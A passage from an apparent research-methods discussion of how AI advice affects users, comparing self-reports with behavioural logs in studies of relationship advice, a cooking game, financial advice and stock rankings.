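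Advice from an AI may also change whom a user consults about the next decision. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model on five consecutive days. They report that seeking advice from an AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek it from other people. Every group talked to an AI, so a change over the five days could also come from thinking about relationships every day. Checking later whom participants actually consulted would provide stronger evidence.

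### What users can report about themselves

Some of these effects are hard to study without asking people. A trading record doesn't contain the investor's confidence, her reasons or her sense that the AI influenced her. People's answers can also explain a behavioural count. In the last three rounds of the kitchen game, three players each had the server cook once instead of twice. One thought the tip made no sense, another wasn't sure whether chopping counted as cooking, and the third had lost track of what the server had done. All three look the same in an adoption count, but to help them a designer would have to give the first player a reason for the tip, reword it for the second and put a counter on the screen for the third.

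The same game shows why a researcher also needs the log. Another player wrote that they had followed the tip but it didn't really help. According to the log, this player followed it in only one of the four rounds.

Some of these errors come from faulty memory or a wish to please the researcher, but even an honest user with a perfect memory can't observe what she would have chosen without the AI, and neither can the researcher. Rahman and colleagues cite a NerdWallet survey in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed AI financial advice said it had hurt their finances. Those people know they lost money, but they can only guess what they would have done with it without the advice.

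Ratings of influence also have no natural unit, so nobody can convert a rating of 5 into a number of changed choices. In the stock-ranking study, less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7) and changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), but the second difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

It is therefore better to combine questionnaire answers with evidence from behavior than to rely on either alone. After their last session, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a separate task in which an AI proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. Researchers can compare the number of impossible ideas each participant submitted with their questionnaire answers. If someone reports little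 reliance on the AI but submitted several of its impossible ideas, researchers have reason to doubt the report.
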